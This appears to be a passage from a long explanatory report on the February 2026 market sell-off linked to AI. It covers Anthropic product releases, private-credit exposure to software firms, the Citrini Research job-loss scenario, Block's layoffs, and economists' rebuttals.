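Anthropic set off two more falls in share prices later in the month. On Friday, February 20, it released Claude Code Security, which searches a program's source code for weaknesses and suggests fixes for a person to approve. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike closed almost 8% lower and Cloudflare a little over 8%. JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure the software they build, dropped nearly 25%. On Monday, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell about another 11%, though by then the Citrini memo and the new tariffs were also weighing on the market.

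JFrog's fall is easier to justify than CrowdStrike's. Claude Code Security looks for flaws in a program before it goes into use, while CrowdStrike detects and stops attackers on computers that are already running. A company with flawless code would still need that protection, since attackers also get in through stolen passwords and badly configured systems. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *AI-Driven Code Analysis* that the tool threatened companies that scan code, such as Snyk and Veracode, but did not increase the threat to CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks. Barclays also thought the tool did not compete with any of the security companies it covered, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026).

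On Monday, February 23, Anthropic published a blog post about COBOL, a decades-old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. Few programmers can read it, so working out what an old system does is the most expensive part of replacing it. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argued that Claude Code could do much of that analysis and cut such projects from years to quarters. Investors saw that this might make it easier for customers to leave IBM. IBM shares fell 13%, which took their loss for February to 27%, according to Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, so they had already lost about 16% earlier in the month.

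IBM replied the same day. In *Lost in Translation*, Rob Thomas (2026) argued that customers pay for the mainframe's speed, security and reliability, whatever language their programs use, and that translating the code doesn't transfer those qualities to another machine. Thomas runs IBM's software business and was defending its sales, but one of his examples is hard to dismiss. IBM already sold an AI tool for analyzing COBOL, and one client had used it to cut a search for redundant code from about eight hours to nearly 30 minutes.

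Neither the idea behind Anthropic's post nor Altruist's tax planning was new. OpenAI had released a tool much like Claude Code Security about four months earlier. The size and timing of the falls make more sense as a response to a pattern of releases than as a judgment of each product on its merits. Each release was further evidence that AI companies meant to sell finished tools to lawyers, security teams and banks, instead of only supplying models to the software companies that served them. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, thought fear was causing much of the decline, with investors asking "who is next" and selling before they had an answer.

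### The loans behind the software companies

The worry also reached private credit, in which investment funds, rather than banks or bond investors, lend to companies. These funds had lent heavily to software companies, often ones that private equity firms had bought with borrowed money. A software company has few buildings or machines that a lender could seize, so the lender relies on customers renewing their subscriptions. Valens Research warned in *Private credit has been quiet* (2026) that this customer "stickiness" was becoming harder to prove.

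BNP Paribas estimated that about a fifth of private credit was exposed to software. *The Other Leverage in Software & AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reported a UBS estimate that 35% of the portfolios of business development companies, US funds that lend to small and midsize businesses, faced disruption from AI. By mid-February, shares of large managers of private funds, including Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl, Apollo and KKR, had fallen 13% to 24% for the year. Analysts asked almost every listed US life insurer about the software companies in its investment portfolio.

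A lender has more protection than a shareholder. Suppose a private equity firm buys a software company for $1 billion, using a $400 million loan. If the company's value falls by 30%, the owners lose half of their $600 million, but the company is still worth $700 million, far more than the loan. The lender could still face trouble later if lower revenue no longer covers the interest or if nobody will refinance the loan when it falls due.

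On February 2, UBS estimated that "aggressive" AI disruption could push the US private credit default rate as high as 13%, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI*. On February 24, it raised the figure to 15%, citing "rapid, severe AI disruption" as a clearer trigger. Bloomberg's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case* (2026) reported that the default rate was then 3% to 5%. Days before UBS raised its estimate, Blue Owl had stopped investors from withdrawing money from one of its private credit funds.

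The 15% was UBS's worst case for defaults, although the market analyst Ed Yardeni described it to clients as losses. Lenders usually recover part of a loan that defaults. If they recovered half, a 15% default rate would cost them 7.5% of what they had lent. AI was also not the only source of strain. Loans from 2021 and 2022, made before interest rates rose, accounted for about half of the loans on which borrowers newly stopped paying as agreed in 2025, according to UBS's *Should investors worry about private credit?* (2026). In that report, published in May, the bank's wealth management arm still expected direct lending to return around 6% over the following year.

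Bond prices give a better idea of how worried lenders were. On February 19, technology companies with low credit ratings had to pay 4.13 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, up from 2.56 points in September, while the average for all low-rated companies was 2.71 points. But lenders had not turned against the whole industry. Highly rated technology companies paid 0.78 points extra, the same as other highly rated borrowers, according to MUFG's *AI Disruption Fears Rolling Through Business Models and Markets* (2026).

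UBS's strategists described a less likely case in which the damage would spread further. If software companies defaulted in large numbers, lenders might demand higher interest from everyone, including the big technology companies that were borrowing to build data centers. The strategists wrote that the effects could undercut "the AI boom itself".

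## The worry that AI would take jobs and shrink demand

The worry about job losses covers much more than loans to software companies, because people who lose their wages buy less from all kinds of businesses. The Citrini memo was the most widely discussed version of this worry in February.

### Who wrote the Citrini scenario

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023 (Fortune, 2026). In *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, Lichtenberg (2026) described him as a former Los Angeles paramedic who had become the top finance writer on Substack. Van Geelen had been warning about office jobs since at least April 2025. The idea for the memo came from its co-author, Alap Shah, whom eFinancialCareers described as a Florida-based AI entrepreneur and investor. Citrini wrote the text, and Shah wrote two companion pieces.

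*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (CitriniResearch, 2026) starts from the question of whether optimists could be right about AI and investors still lose money. The authors did not offer the scenario as a prediction, and when the text returns to February 2026 in its last lines, they write that they are "certain some of these scenarios won't materialize". A summary of the Odd Lots podcast interview *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026) gives the probability as 10–15%. Even a one-in-ten chance of a 38% fall in share prices is an expected loss of 3.8%, so an investor could think the scenario unlikely and still want to act on it.

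### How the crisis unfolds

The story begins with AI coding tools. In the summer of 2026, a procurement manager at a large company tells a software vendor that OpenAI's engineers could replace its product, and gets a 30% discount. Vendors under such pressure cut staff and spend some of the savings on AI. Those that charge per user also lose revenue when their clients cut jobs. When the clients of ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, cut 15% of their workers, they cancel 15% of their licenses, and ServiceNow lays off 15% of its own staff.

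By early 2027, AI agents also do much of people's shopping. An agent compares 20 delivery apps for every meal and looks for a new insurer every year, which few people have the patience to do. Delivery companies, insurers and real estate agents lose the extra money they made from customers who stayed with them out of habit, and card companies lose fees as agents switch to cheaper ways of paying.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
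|---|---|
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 peaks near 8,000, while US job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| April–June 2027 | The US economy is in recession |
| July–September 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000, and the software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan |
| November 2027 | Share prices crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak |

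Most recessions eventually correct themselves. When builders have put up too many houses, construction slows, interest rates fall, and building becomes worthwhile again. In Citrini's scenario, the spiral has "no natural brake" because AI keeps getting better and cheaper whatever happens to demand. Companies lay off workers, their profits rise, and they put some of the savings into AI that allows further layoffs. Laid-off workers spend less, so sales weaken at companies that sell to consumers. Those companies protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff.

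Falling sales might be expected to stop companies from spending more on AI. The memo answers this with an example of one company's yearly costs:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $100 million | $70 million | −$30 million |
| AI | $5 million | $20 million | +$15 million |
| Total | $105 million | $90 million | −$15 million |

The company spends four times as much on AI even though its total costs fall by 14%. If most companies did the same, AI suppliers would prosper while the economy shrank. In the scenario, Nvidia still reports record revenue in 2027, and the hyperscalers spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers, at least roughly the pace they planned for 2026. So anyone who was convinced by the Citrini memo had little reason to worry about overinvestment.

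### What "Ghost GDP" means

The company in the example may produce as much as before, so the economy's measured output need not fall at first. But its employees have lost $30 million in wages. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". The memo describes a hypothetical cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but spends nothing on restaurants or vacations.

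The name is a little misleading, since in national accounts every dollar of output is also a dollar of someone's income. Half of the $30 million goes to AI suppliers and half becomes profit. Whether demand falls depends on how much of the money the new recipients spend. Suppose employees spent 90 cents of each dollar, while the suppliers and shareholders spend 50 cents. Spending then drops from $27 million to $15 million. If the new recipients spent all of it, total demand would not fall, though different businesses would benefit.

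Citrini assumed that little of the money would return to ordinary households. In the scenario, workers' share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028, after taking half a century to fall from 64% to 56%. The day after the memo appeared, Lichtenberg objected that cheaper goods would also let households buy more with the same income. Economists soon made broader criticisms.

### How a few layoffs could cut spending so much

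The memo estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without) by 3–4%.

The memo attributes 50% of US jobs and about 75% of discretionary spending to white-collar workers. Even if 2% of these workers lost their jobs and stopped all their discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 2% × 75% = 1.5%, which is at most half of Citrini's estimate.

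To reach 3–4%, the layoffs would have to hit people who spend far more than the average office worker. Citrini said the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. Two percent of white-collar jobs is 1% of all jobs, so if every layoff fell on that top 10%, the people affected would account for about 5% of spending. They would have to cut their spending by 60% to 80% for total spending to fall 3–4%. Some would have little choice, like the memo's example of a product manager who earned $180,000 a year at Salesforce and makes $45,000 driving for Uber. The memo also includes the possibility that people who still have jobs would start saving more out of fear.

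The estimate is possible only if AI replaces mainly senior, highly paid people or frightens many others. High earners can live on their savings for two or three quarters, so official data would not show the problem until it was well under way. A few months of healthy consumer spending would therefore not disprove the scenario.

### From lost wages to bad loans

The financial part of the scenario starts with the private credit funds that had lent to software companies. Their managers reassure everyone that investors cannot suddenly withdraw their money. But some of that money is households' retirement savings, invested through life insurers that firms such as Apollo and KKR had bought. As the loans go bad, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against those loans. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets when few investors want to buy.

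Mortgages are a much bigger market, at about $13 trillion. In 2008, many US borrowers had never been able to afford their loans. The borrowers in Citrini's scenario have excellent credit records and made 20% down payments, but their lenders assumed they would keep earning about the same for up to 30 years. By June 2028 in the scenario, house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle, and more borrowers are missing payments.

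In the memo, missed mortgage payments are still well below 2008 levels, and the narrator fears a full mortgage crisis later in the year. If it came, the narrator would expect the fall in the S&P 500 to approach 57%, which would take the index to about 3,500. Some summaries exaggerated the mortgage trouble in the memo. Lichtenberg, for example, wrote that prime borrowers default and bring down the mortgage market.

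The government has trouble responding because it raises much of its revenue by taxing wages. Federal receipts are 12% below forecast just as more people need help. The Federal Reserve can ease the strain on borrowers by cutting interest rates, but that would not give a company a reason to rehire people whose work AI does for $200 a month.

### Others who voiced the worry

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, had published a warning on X earlier in February. It had 85 million views by the end of the month, according to Lichtenberg. In the version Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when few people outside China were taking Covid seriously. He wrote that he no longer did the technical part of his job, and that he would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it built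 and tested. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years, or perhaps sooner.

Shumer's claim was about what AI can do, and he said little about consumer spending. His account is useful evidence about software work, although he runs a company that sells AI products. It is weaker evidence about layoffs, because an employer still has to reorganize the work, and Shumer expected regulation, legal liability and the need for physical presence to slow the change in some fields. He advised people to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI, build up savings and be careful about new debt. If millions of people started saving more and borrowing more cautiously at once, they would cause some of the fall in demand that Citrini described.

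He also cited a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That prediction fits poorly with Citrini's estimate for spending, because entry-level workers are rarely among the top 10% of earners. Their job losses would do less immediate damage to demand than losses among top earners.

Albert Edwards, an analyst at the French bank Société Générale, wrote that the doomsday scenario was "not for 2028" because it had already arrived. His evidence was mostly about American consumers, who he argued were "running on fumes" after years in which companies had raised prices by more than they needed to, and incomes had stalled. This squeeze could weaken demand without AI replacing any workers. The bank stresses that his views are not its own.

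Laks Ganapathi, who founded the research firm Unicus, had published a similar forecast in mid-January. She expected companies to use AI to cut many jobs and some companies to disappear. She also expected high unemployment and stubborn inflation to last into the second half of 2026. Prices fall in Citrini's scenario, so the two forecasts would call for different responses from a central bank. Ganapathi also doubted there would be one clear collapse. She thought many people would live through a recession while others pointed to data showing the economy was fine.

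Large banks had a milder form of the worry. Citigroup thought AI would "eventually" raise unemployment and push prices down. Goldman Sachs said the effects might come sooner than its ten-year forecast assumed, but still thought a gradual change was most likely. Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, also mentioned warnings about jobs from Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division.

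Lichtenberg found that Nicole James's career resembled that of the product manager in the memo. James had built Snapchat's content team and then worked at an animation studio that laid off half its staff in 2023 when it turned to AI. She had sent out hundreds of applications since then and was working in a shop. But James wondered whether a slump in the entertainment industry was a bigger cause than AI, which is hard to tell from a single case.

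### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

Block, whose layoffs Futurism cited, owns Square, which provides payment systems to shops and restaurants, and Cash App, a consumer app for payments, banking and loans. On Thursday, February 26, Block released its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, in which chief executive Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, wrote that the company was shrinking "by nearly half", from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000.

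Reports differed on the size of the cut because Dorsey's phrase, "nearly half", does not quite match his numbers. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) kept his wording, while Lichtenberg used 40%, the cut from 10,000 people to 6,000. The true figure was probably a little above 40%, since Block started with more than 10,000 employees and ended with fewer than 6,000.

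Dorsey explained the layoffs by saying that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", so a much smaller team could do more and better work. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. He chose one large cut over a series of smaller ones and presented it as the more honest option, according to eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*.

Block was financially healthy. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services, had grown 24% in the last quarter of 2025. In the same letter, the company raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit to $12.20 billion, up 18% from 2025. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that Block's shares were up more than 20% before the market opened on Friday. They kept most of that gain. Investors were responding to the good results and higher forecast as well as to the layoffs, so the jump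 does not measure what they thought of replacing workers with AI.

### Was AI the real reason?

Critics suspected "AI-washing", in which a company presents ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described both this cynicism and fear of job losses. Critics of Dorsey's explanation pointed largely to Block's hiring, which had taken the company from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022 (Small, 2026, *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming 'AI Innovation.' Critics Blame 'AI-Washing.'*). Block's shares had also fallen 40% since early 2025, which put pressure on managers to cut costs, and the company had been restructuring and eliminating jobs since 2024.

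Dorsey conceded part of this criticism the day after the announcement, saying "we over-hired during Covid" because he had built separate organizations for Square and Cash App (Payment Expert, 2026). But he had merged them in mid-2024, and he argued that lending and banking had since made the business more complex. Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, also rejected the criticism, saying "I don't think this is about bloat" in an interview that Fortune (2026) published in March.

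Both sides could cite Block's gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 before the pandemic, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. By that measure, Block was already twice as productive as before its hiring spree, which weakens the claim that it was simply employing thousands of idle people. But growth in lending could explain some of the improvement, since loans made through an app need few extra staff.

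Block is targeting gross profit of more than $2 million per employee in 2026, but most of the promised improvement comes from having fewer employees. Gross profit of $12.20 billion works out to $2.03 million per employee with a staff of 6,000, compared with $1.22 million if Block had kept 10,000. The improvement would be the same whether AI or earlier overhiring had made the jobs unnecessary.

Block seems to have made the cuts in some haste. Dorsey said that the company went from considering the idea to carrying it out in about three weeks. It had kept some extra positions in case it made mistakes, "which we did", he admitted in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in April. By mid-March, Block had rehired about four of the 4,000 people it had laid off, and one of them said the company had blamed a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off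 employees* (2026). That is too few to be evidence that Block had misjudged how many people it needed.

Dorsey's emphasis has also changed. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he attributed the cuts to a chain of command that slowed information, and wanted a company with fewer bosses. That could still involve AI, if software now passes on information that managers used to relay. But a company can remove layers of management without AI, as many did long before 2026.

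Overhiring and AI probably both contributed to the job cuts at Block. The company had more people than it needed, for reasons Dorsey acknowledged, and AI tools may have led him to think he could cut much deeper than he otherwise would have dared.

### What Block has reported since

Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in May. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out certain costs, was a record $728 million. Much of the difference probably comes from severance and other restructuring costs, which were about $495 million, near the top of the range Block had forecast.

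The filing also contained the company's best evidence that AI was doing some of the work. By mid-April, each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to Block's live software as in January. An internal tool called Builderbot was making 15% of all changes almost by itself, with a person giving final approval. The rate at which changes caused incidents was down more than 70% from a year earlier.

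Some of the rise per engineer could come from having fewer engineers. If Block had cut 40% of its engineers and the rest had kept the total number of changes the same, each would have made about 1.7 times as many. A rise to 2.5 times would mean that the total had grown by half, which is hard to explain by overhiring alone. But Block did not give the total, and the number of changes is a poor measure of how useful they are. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before and that other businesses could copy its approach, as Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*.

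Block's adjusted operating income rose to $923 million in the third quarter from $480 million a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit to $12.63 billion, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). It expected a further 15% growth in 2027. Block had not needed the 4,000 people to keep growing in the short term. That is consistent with Dorsey's account, but also with Block simply having employed too many people.

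AI products had contributed little directly by then, and Block expected its first revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Much of the growth came from Cash App, whose gross profit rose 27%, helped by banking and lending. Block's losses on transactions and loans rose 66%, or about $240 million, to $601.7 million. Gross profit does not include those losses, but their increase offset roughly two-fifths of its growth that quarter.

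Block's product development spending fell 11% from a year earlier to $636 million, according to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, which published the article, took this as a sign that AI and automation were filling in for missing staff. The drop is small compared with the 40% cut in Block's workforce. Block may have spent some of the savings on AI, like the company in Citrini's example, or most of the layoffs may have been in other departments.

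Block would also be among the first companies to suffer if Dorsey's prediction came true and the Citrini scenario followed. It lends to consumers who need their wages to repay it and serves small shops that depend on those consumers. In November, Ahuja told Reuters that customers were still spending strongly and repaying their Cash App loans well.

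## The view that the fears were overdone

Several economists and banks answered the Citrini memo within the week. Most expected AI to change many jobs but doubted that it could wreck the economy. Their reasons differed, and some had worries of their own.

On February 24, Frank Flight of Citadel Securities published one of the most detailed replies. The firm is a market maker, so it stands ready to buy and sell securities and earns a small margin on each trade. It can make money whether prices rise or fall, so it had no obvious stake in the argument about jobs. But Flight was writing for the firm's professional clients, and the firm says his note is not investment research and falls outside the US and European rules for it.

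### Flight's evidence on jobs and adoption

Flight first noted that job postings for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% from a year earlier, although Citrini's crisis starts with software. However, a growth rate doesn't show the level of postings. If they had halved and then risen 11%, they would still be more than 40% below their old peak.

The figure also comes too early to refute the memo. CitriniResearch dated the sharp fall in job postings to November and December 2026, and wrote of February that the feedback loops "have not begun". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrongly said that Citrini had described software and consulting jobs as already collapsing.

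Flight also cited a survey of working-age Americans. He argued that if AI were about to replace workers on a large scale, the share of people using it for work every day should be climbing faster and faster, but it was "unexpectedly stable". This is reasonable evidence that most offices had not yet reorganized around AI, but weaker evidence about what AI could replace, because the survey measures how many people use AI, not how much work they do with it. An engineer who hands a whole project to AI agents and a colleague who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email each count as one daily user.

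He also expected adoption to follow an S-curve, as it had with earlier technologies. Companies take up a new tool slowly, then quickly as it gets cheaper, then slowly again once the easiest uses are taken. AI might improve itself quickly, but the companies using it would still have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and change how they work. But the middle of an S-curve is steep, and nobody can tell from the early part how high the curve will go. Citrini had anticipated the S-curve argument with a joke about professors who fit a new curve to the data every year.

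Flight's last argument was that the cost of computing would slow the replacement of office workers. Replacing them would take far more chips and electricity than AI was using, and the extra demand would push up the price of computing. Companies would keep people for any task where computing cost more. The shortages that Microsoft and Alphabet reported in the same month make this plausible in the short run.

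This protection depends on the gap between the cost of a worker and the cost of the computing that would replace them. If an hour of someone's work costs $50 and the computing to replace it costs $40, a 25% rise in the price of computing saves the job. If the computing costs $5, its price would have to rise tenfold. Citrini assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, so the two sides disagreed about whether the supply of computing or the demand for it would grow faster.

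### Can output rise while demand collapses?

Flight's main theoretical objection came from national accounting. A country's output equals the spending on it:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports (exports minus imports), so if AI raises output, at least one of these must rise too. Flight wrote that output could not go on rising while total demand collapsed, because that "violates accounting identities".

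For example, suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade produces $100 of goods. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive and owners spend 50 cents, as in the earlier "Ghost GDP" example. AI then moves 10% of all income from wages to profits.

| | Before | After, if owners invest more | After, if investment stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $50 | $43.3 |
| Profits | $40 | $50 | $43.3 |
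| Consumption | $74 | $70 | $60.7 |
| Investment | $26 | $30 | $26 |
| Output | $100 | $100 | $86.7 |

When $10 moves from workers to owners, workers spend $9 less and owners spend $5 more, so consumption falls by $4. If the extra $4 saved goes into new buildings and machines, output stays at $100. If it doesn't, shops are left with $4 of goods they cannot sell, so they order less. Incomes then fall, people spend less again, and output settles at $86.7.

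Output equals consumption plus investment in all three columns. The accounting therefore excludes a lasting boom in output that nobody buys, but it does not exclude a recession. (The example is harsher than a real economy in one way, since governments and central banks would try to soften the fall. It is kinder in another, since businesses with falling sales usually invest less.)

So the effect on demand depends on what the owners do with the money. In early 2026 they were clearly spending it. AI companies' capital spending began to exceed their operating cash flow in late 2025, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. But if disappointing returns made them stop building, this support for demand would shrink. Overinvestment could therefore make the job-loss worry more serious.

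Robert Armstrong, who writes the Unhedged column in the Financial Times, made the same accounting objection. He added that companies invest only if they expect people to eventually buy what the investment produces, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*. Armstrong meant this as a reason to doubt the scenario, but it also implies that an investment boom cannot make up for weak consumption forever.

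### What the argument leaves standing

Citrini's story is mostly consistent with the accounting. In 2026 companies invest their record profits in AI, and output grows quickly, as it can when investment rises. Real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then falls for two quarters in a row. The hyperscalers keep spending at roughly their 2026 pace, but level investment adds nothing to growth, so it cannot offset a further fall in consumption.

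The memo is less consistent about what comes next. In June 2028, with unemployment above 10%, its narrator says "the output is still there" but no longer reaches households. Flight's objection applies to that claim and to the phrase "Ghost GDP".

The size of the income shift also matters. In Citrini's scenario, workers' share of GDP falls by ten percentage points in four years, the same shift as in the example. At the example's spending rates, consumption would fall by 4% of GDP. Flight puts AI capex at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $32.5 trillion and a fall in consumption of around $1.3 trillion a year. Offsetting that with investment would take extra spending equal to twice the hyperscalers' plan for 2026.

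Flight accepted that labor's share of income "could collapse" if companies could replace people easily enough. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies switch between inputs when their relative price changes. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to labor and companies use 5% more of it for each hour of labor, their spending on AI falls relative to wages. If they use 30% more, that spending rises relative to wages, and workers receive a smaller share of income.

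Even then, Flight argued, owners would spend or invest some of their gains and governments would step in. He thought a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, few investment opportunities and unlimited computing power. That may be right for a lasting slump, but an ordinary recession needs much less, as the last column of the table shows.

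Smith (2026), an economics blogger, also thought that AI probably would not crash the economy and that "we know how to deal with it" if it did. In the example, a government could tax away the extra $10 of profit, pay it to workers and restore consumption to $74. Citrini's fictional Congress discusses similar payments but fails to agree on them in time, so on this point the two sides differ more about politics than economics.

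### Engels' pause

Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst at SK Ventures, wrote to Armstrong about a period when growth did little for workers. The economic historian Robert Allen named it "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels' account of English factory workers in the 1840s. Armstrong told readers on February 25 that this period could support a more careful version of the Citrini scenario. The British growth rates below come from *Engels’ pause* (Allen 2009).

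| Period | Output per worker | Average wage after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital more valuable, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% in the middle of the 19th. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them. Wages began to keep pace with output only when the country had built up enough capital for the new technology.

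Crafts (2020) disputes Allen's figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Using newer estimates of output and prices, he found that labor's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4%. The difference comes largely from how they adjusted wages for inflation. Allen used the cost of living, which shows what workers could buy, while Crafts used the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Crafts's measure is better for calculating labor's share of national income because it compares wages with the value of what employers sold.

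Crafts estimated that profits gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Real wages rose only 11.6% in the 50 years to 1820, but output per worker grew only 15.9%. Crafts concluded that economists who want a historical example of machines sharply reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere".

Even on Allen's figures, the pause is a poor precedent for a crash. Output grew throughout, partly because owners invested their profits, as in the middle column of the earlier table. The pause works better as an argument against taking comfort from growth alone, since it lasted 60 years, longer than most people's working lives.

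Allen told Armstrong that a second pause in wage growth had begun in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, traces wages in the two countries over four centuries and reports that they grew on average from 1840 until the 1970s and then stagnated. If he is right, wages can grow slowly through decades of rising consumption, but the slowdown also began long before modern AI.

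In February, analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote that recent productivity gains had been going to corporate profits while labor's share of GDP fell. Adjusted for the business cycle, wages made up 75.9% to 81.4% of US net national income every year from 1963 to 2019, according to The Market Monetarist's *The Forgotten Greenspan Rule*. The share had left that range by the second quarter of 2026, and The Market Monetarist linked the change to Federal Reserve policy.

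Avent, in *Alphaville and other things*, described how AI could prolong the trend even if it replaced few workers. The AI boom needs so much investment that capital could become scarce, as it was in Allen's account, and the owners of capital could then claim most of the gains.

### Falling prices and new jobs

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, immediately rejected the scenario in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He relied on Say's Law, the principle that producing goods also creates the income to buy them. He argued that if AI companies earn billions, somebody must be paying them, and that if AI greatly increases the supply of goods, prices must fall until people can afford to buy them. Lower prices also make people's savings worth more, which encourages them to spend. Cowen did not claim that everyone would be happy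 with how the income was divided.

Falling prices are harder on people with debts. A household that earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 a year on its mortgage has $70,000 left. If all prices and wages fall by 10%, it earns $90,000 but still owes $30,000. The remaining $60,000 buys what $66,700 did before, so the household is about 5% worse off although nobody has lost a job. Cowen's reply does not address this, and the crisis Citrini describes depends heavily on mortgages.

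Barro argued in *Good Things Are Good* that if competition wipes out the profit margins of DoorDash, one of the companies Citrini expected AI agents to ruin, the money goes to diners, drivers and restaurants, who can spend it on something else. In Citrini's own memo, for example, the commission for a buyer's agent drops from at least 2.5% to less than 1%, a saving of more than $7,500 on a $500,000 house. Barro's argument works well for lost profit margins but applies less well to a laid-off employee, whose lost salary is much larger than any saving on deliveries.

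Morgan Stanley expected AI to create new kinds of work. Its examples, Lichtenberg reported, included chief AI officers, computational geneticists and people who combine the roles of product manager and engineer, building prototypes by describing them to an AI model. These examples do not show how many people will hold such jobs, and each company would need only one chief AI officer.

Flight made a broader historical argument, citing the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour working week by the early 21st century. Keynes was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to buy more instead of working much less. Citrini accepted that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed for two centuries. It gave the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. But it argued that AI would also learn to do the new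 jobs. Past data cannot show whether that is right, because no earlier machine could do such a wide range of office work.

Executives who sell AI, and whose businesses benefit from calming these fears, were also reassuring. David Stout, chief executive of webAI, called it absurd to think AI could really replace humans, but he expected companies to use it to identify employees who contribute little and let them go. Amrish Singh, who runs the insurance software company Liberate, said claims would still need human judgment. He estimated that about $25 of every $100 spent on handling a claim goes to tasks such as answering calls and emails, where AI could save a great deal.

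### Was the selling a panic?

Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, thought the "apocalyptic narrative" fitted poorly with economic theory and compared the selling to a bank run set off by false rumors. Even a sound bank can fail this way, because it needs most depositors to leave their money in, and anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to get out first. Irigoyen also blamed crowded positions, in which many investors owned the same shares and tried to sell them at once.

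The comparison explains how prices can fall quickly on little news. It fits private credit funds better than software companies, because a fund's investors can ask for their money back, as Blue Owl's had, while a software company does not lose its customers when its share price drops.

Lichtenberg also cited warnings from Paul Donovan of UBS and Torsten Slok of Apollo that small private investors now had enough influence to make markets vulnerable to viral stories. Such investors traded a record $5.4 trillion of shares and exchange-traded funds in 2025, though that figure does not show who sold on February 23. Donovan's quoted remarks were about consumers. He said they judged the economy by the "sensationalized media output of their smartphone" and noticed rising grocery prices more than falling television prices.

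Slok acknowledged that a recession would become more likely if AI fell short of expectations, and that a sharp rise in unemployment caused by AI could disrupt the economy and financial markets. His employer, Apollo, had an unusually direct interest in the debate. It owns the life insurer Athene, and in Citrini's story Apollo's shares fall 22% in two days after a warning about Athene's finances. That interest makes his acknowledgment of the unemployment risk more persuasive.

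### Sceptics with worries of their own

Ed Yardeni's firm, which sells research to investors, called the selling "AI derangement syndrome" in an email to clients. Yardeni thought AI was making workers more productive "rather than making them extinct", according to Finviz. But Fortune (2026) reported that he had also written that AI was "speed skating on ice", because new AI code and hardware were making older versions obsolete so quickly. Anyone who has just bought the older version stands to lose from this, which is a reason to take the worry about overinvestment seriously.

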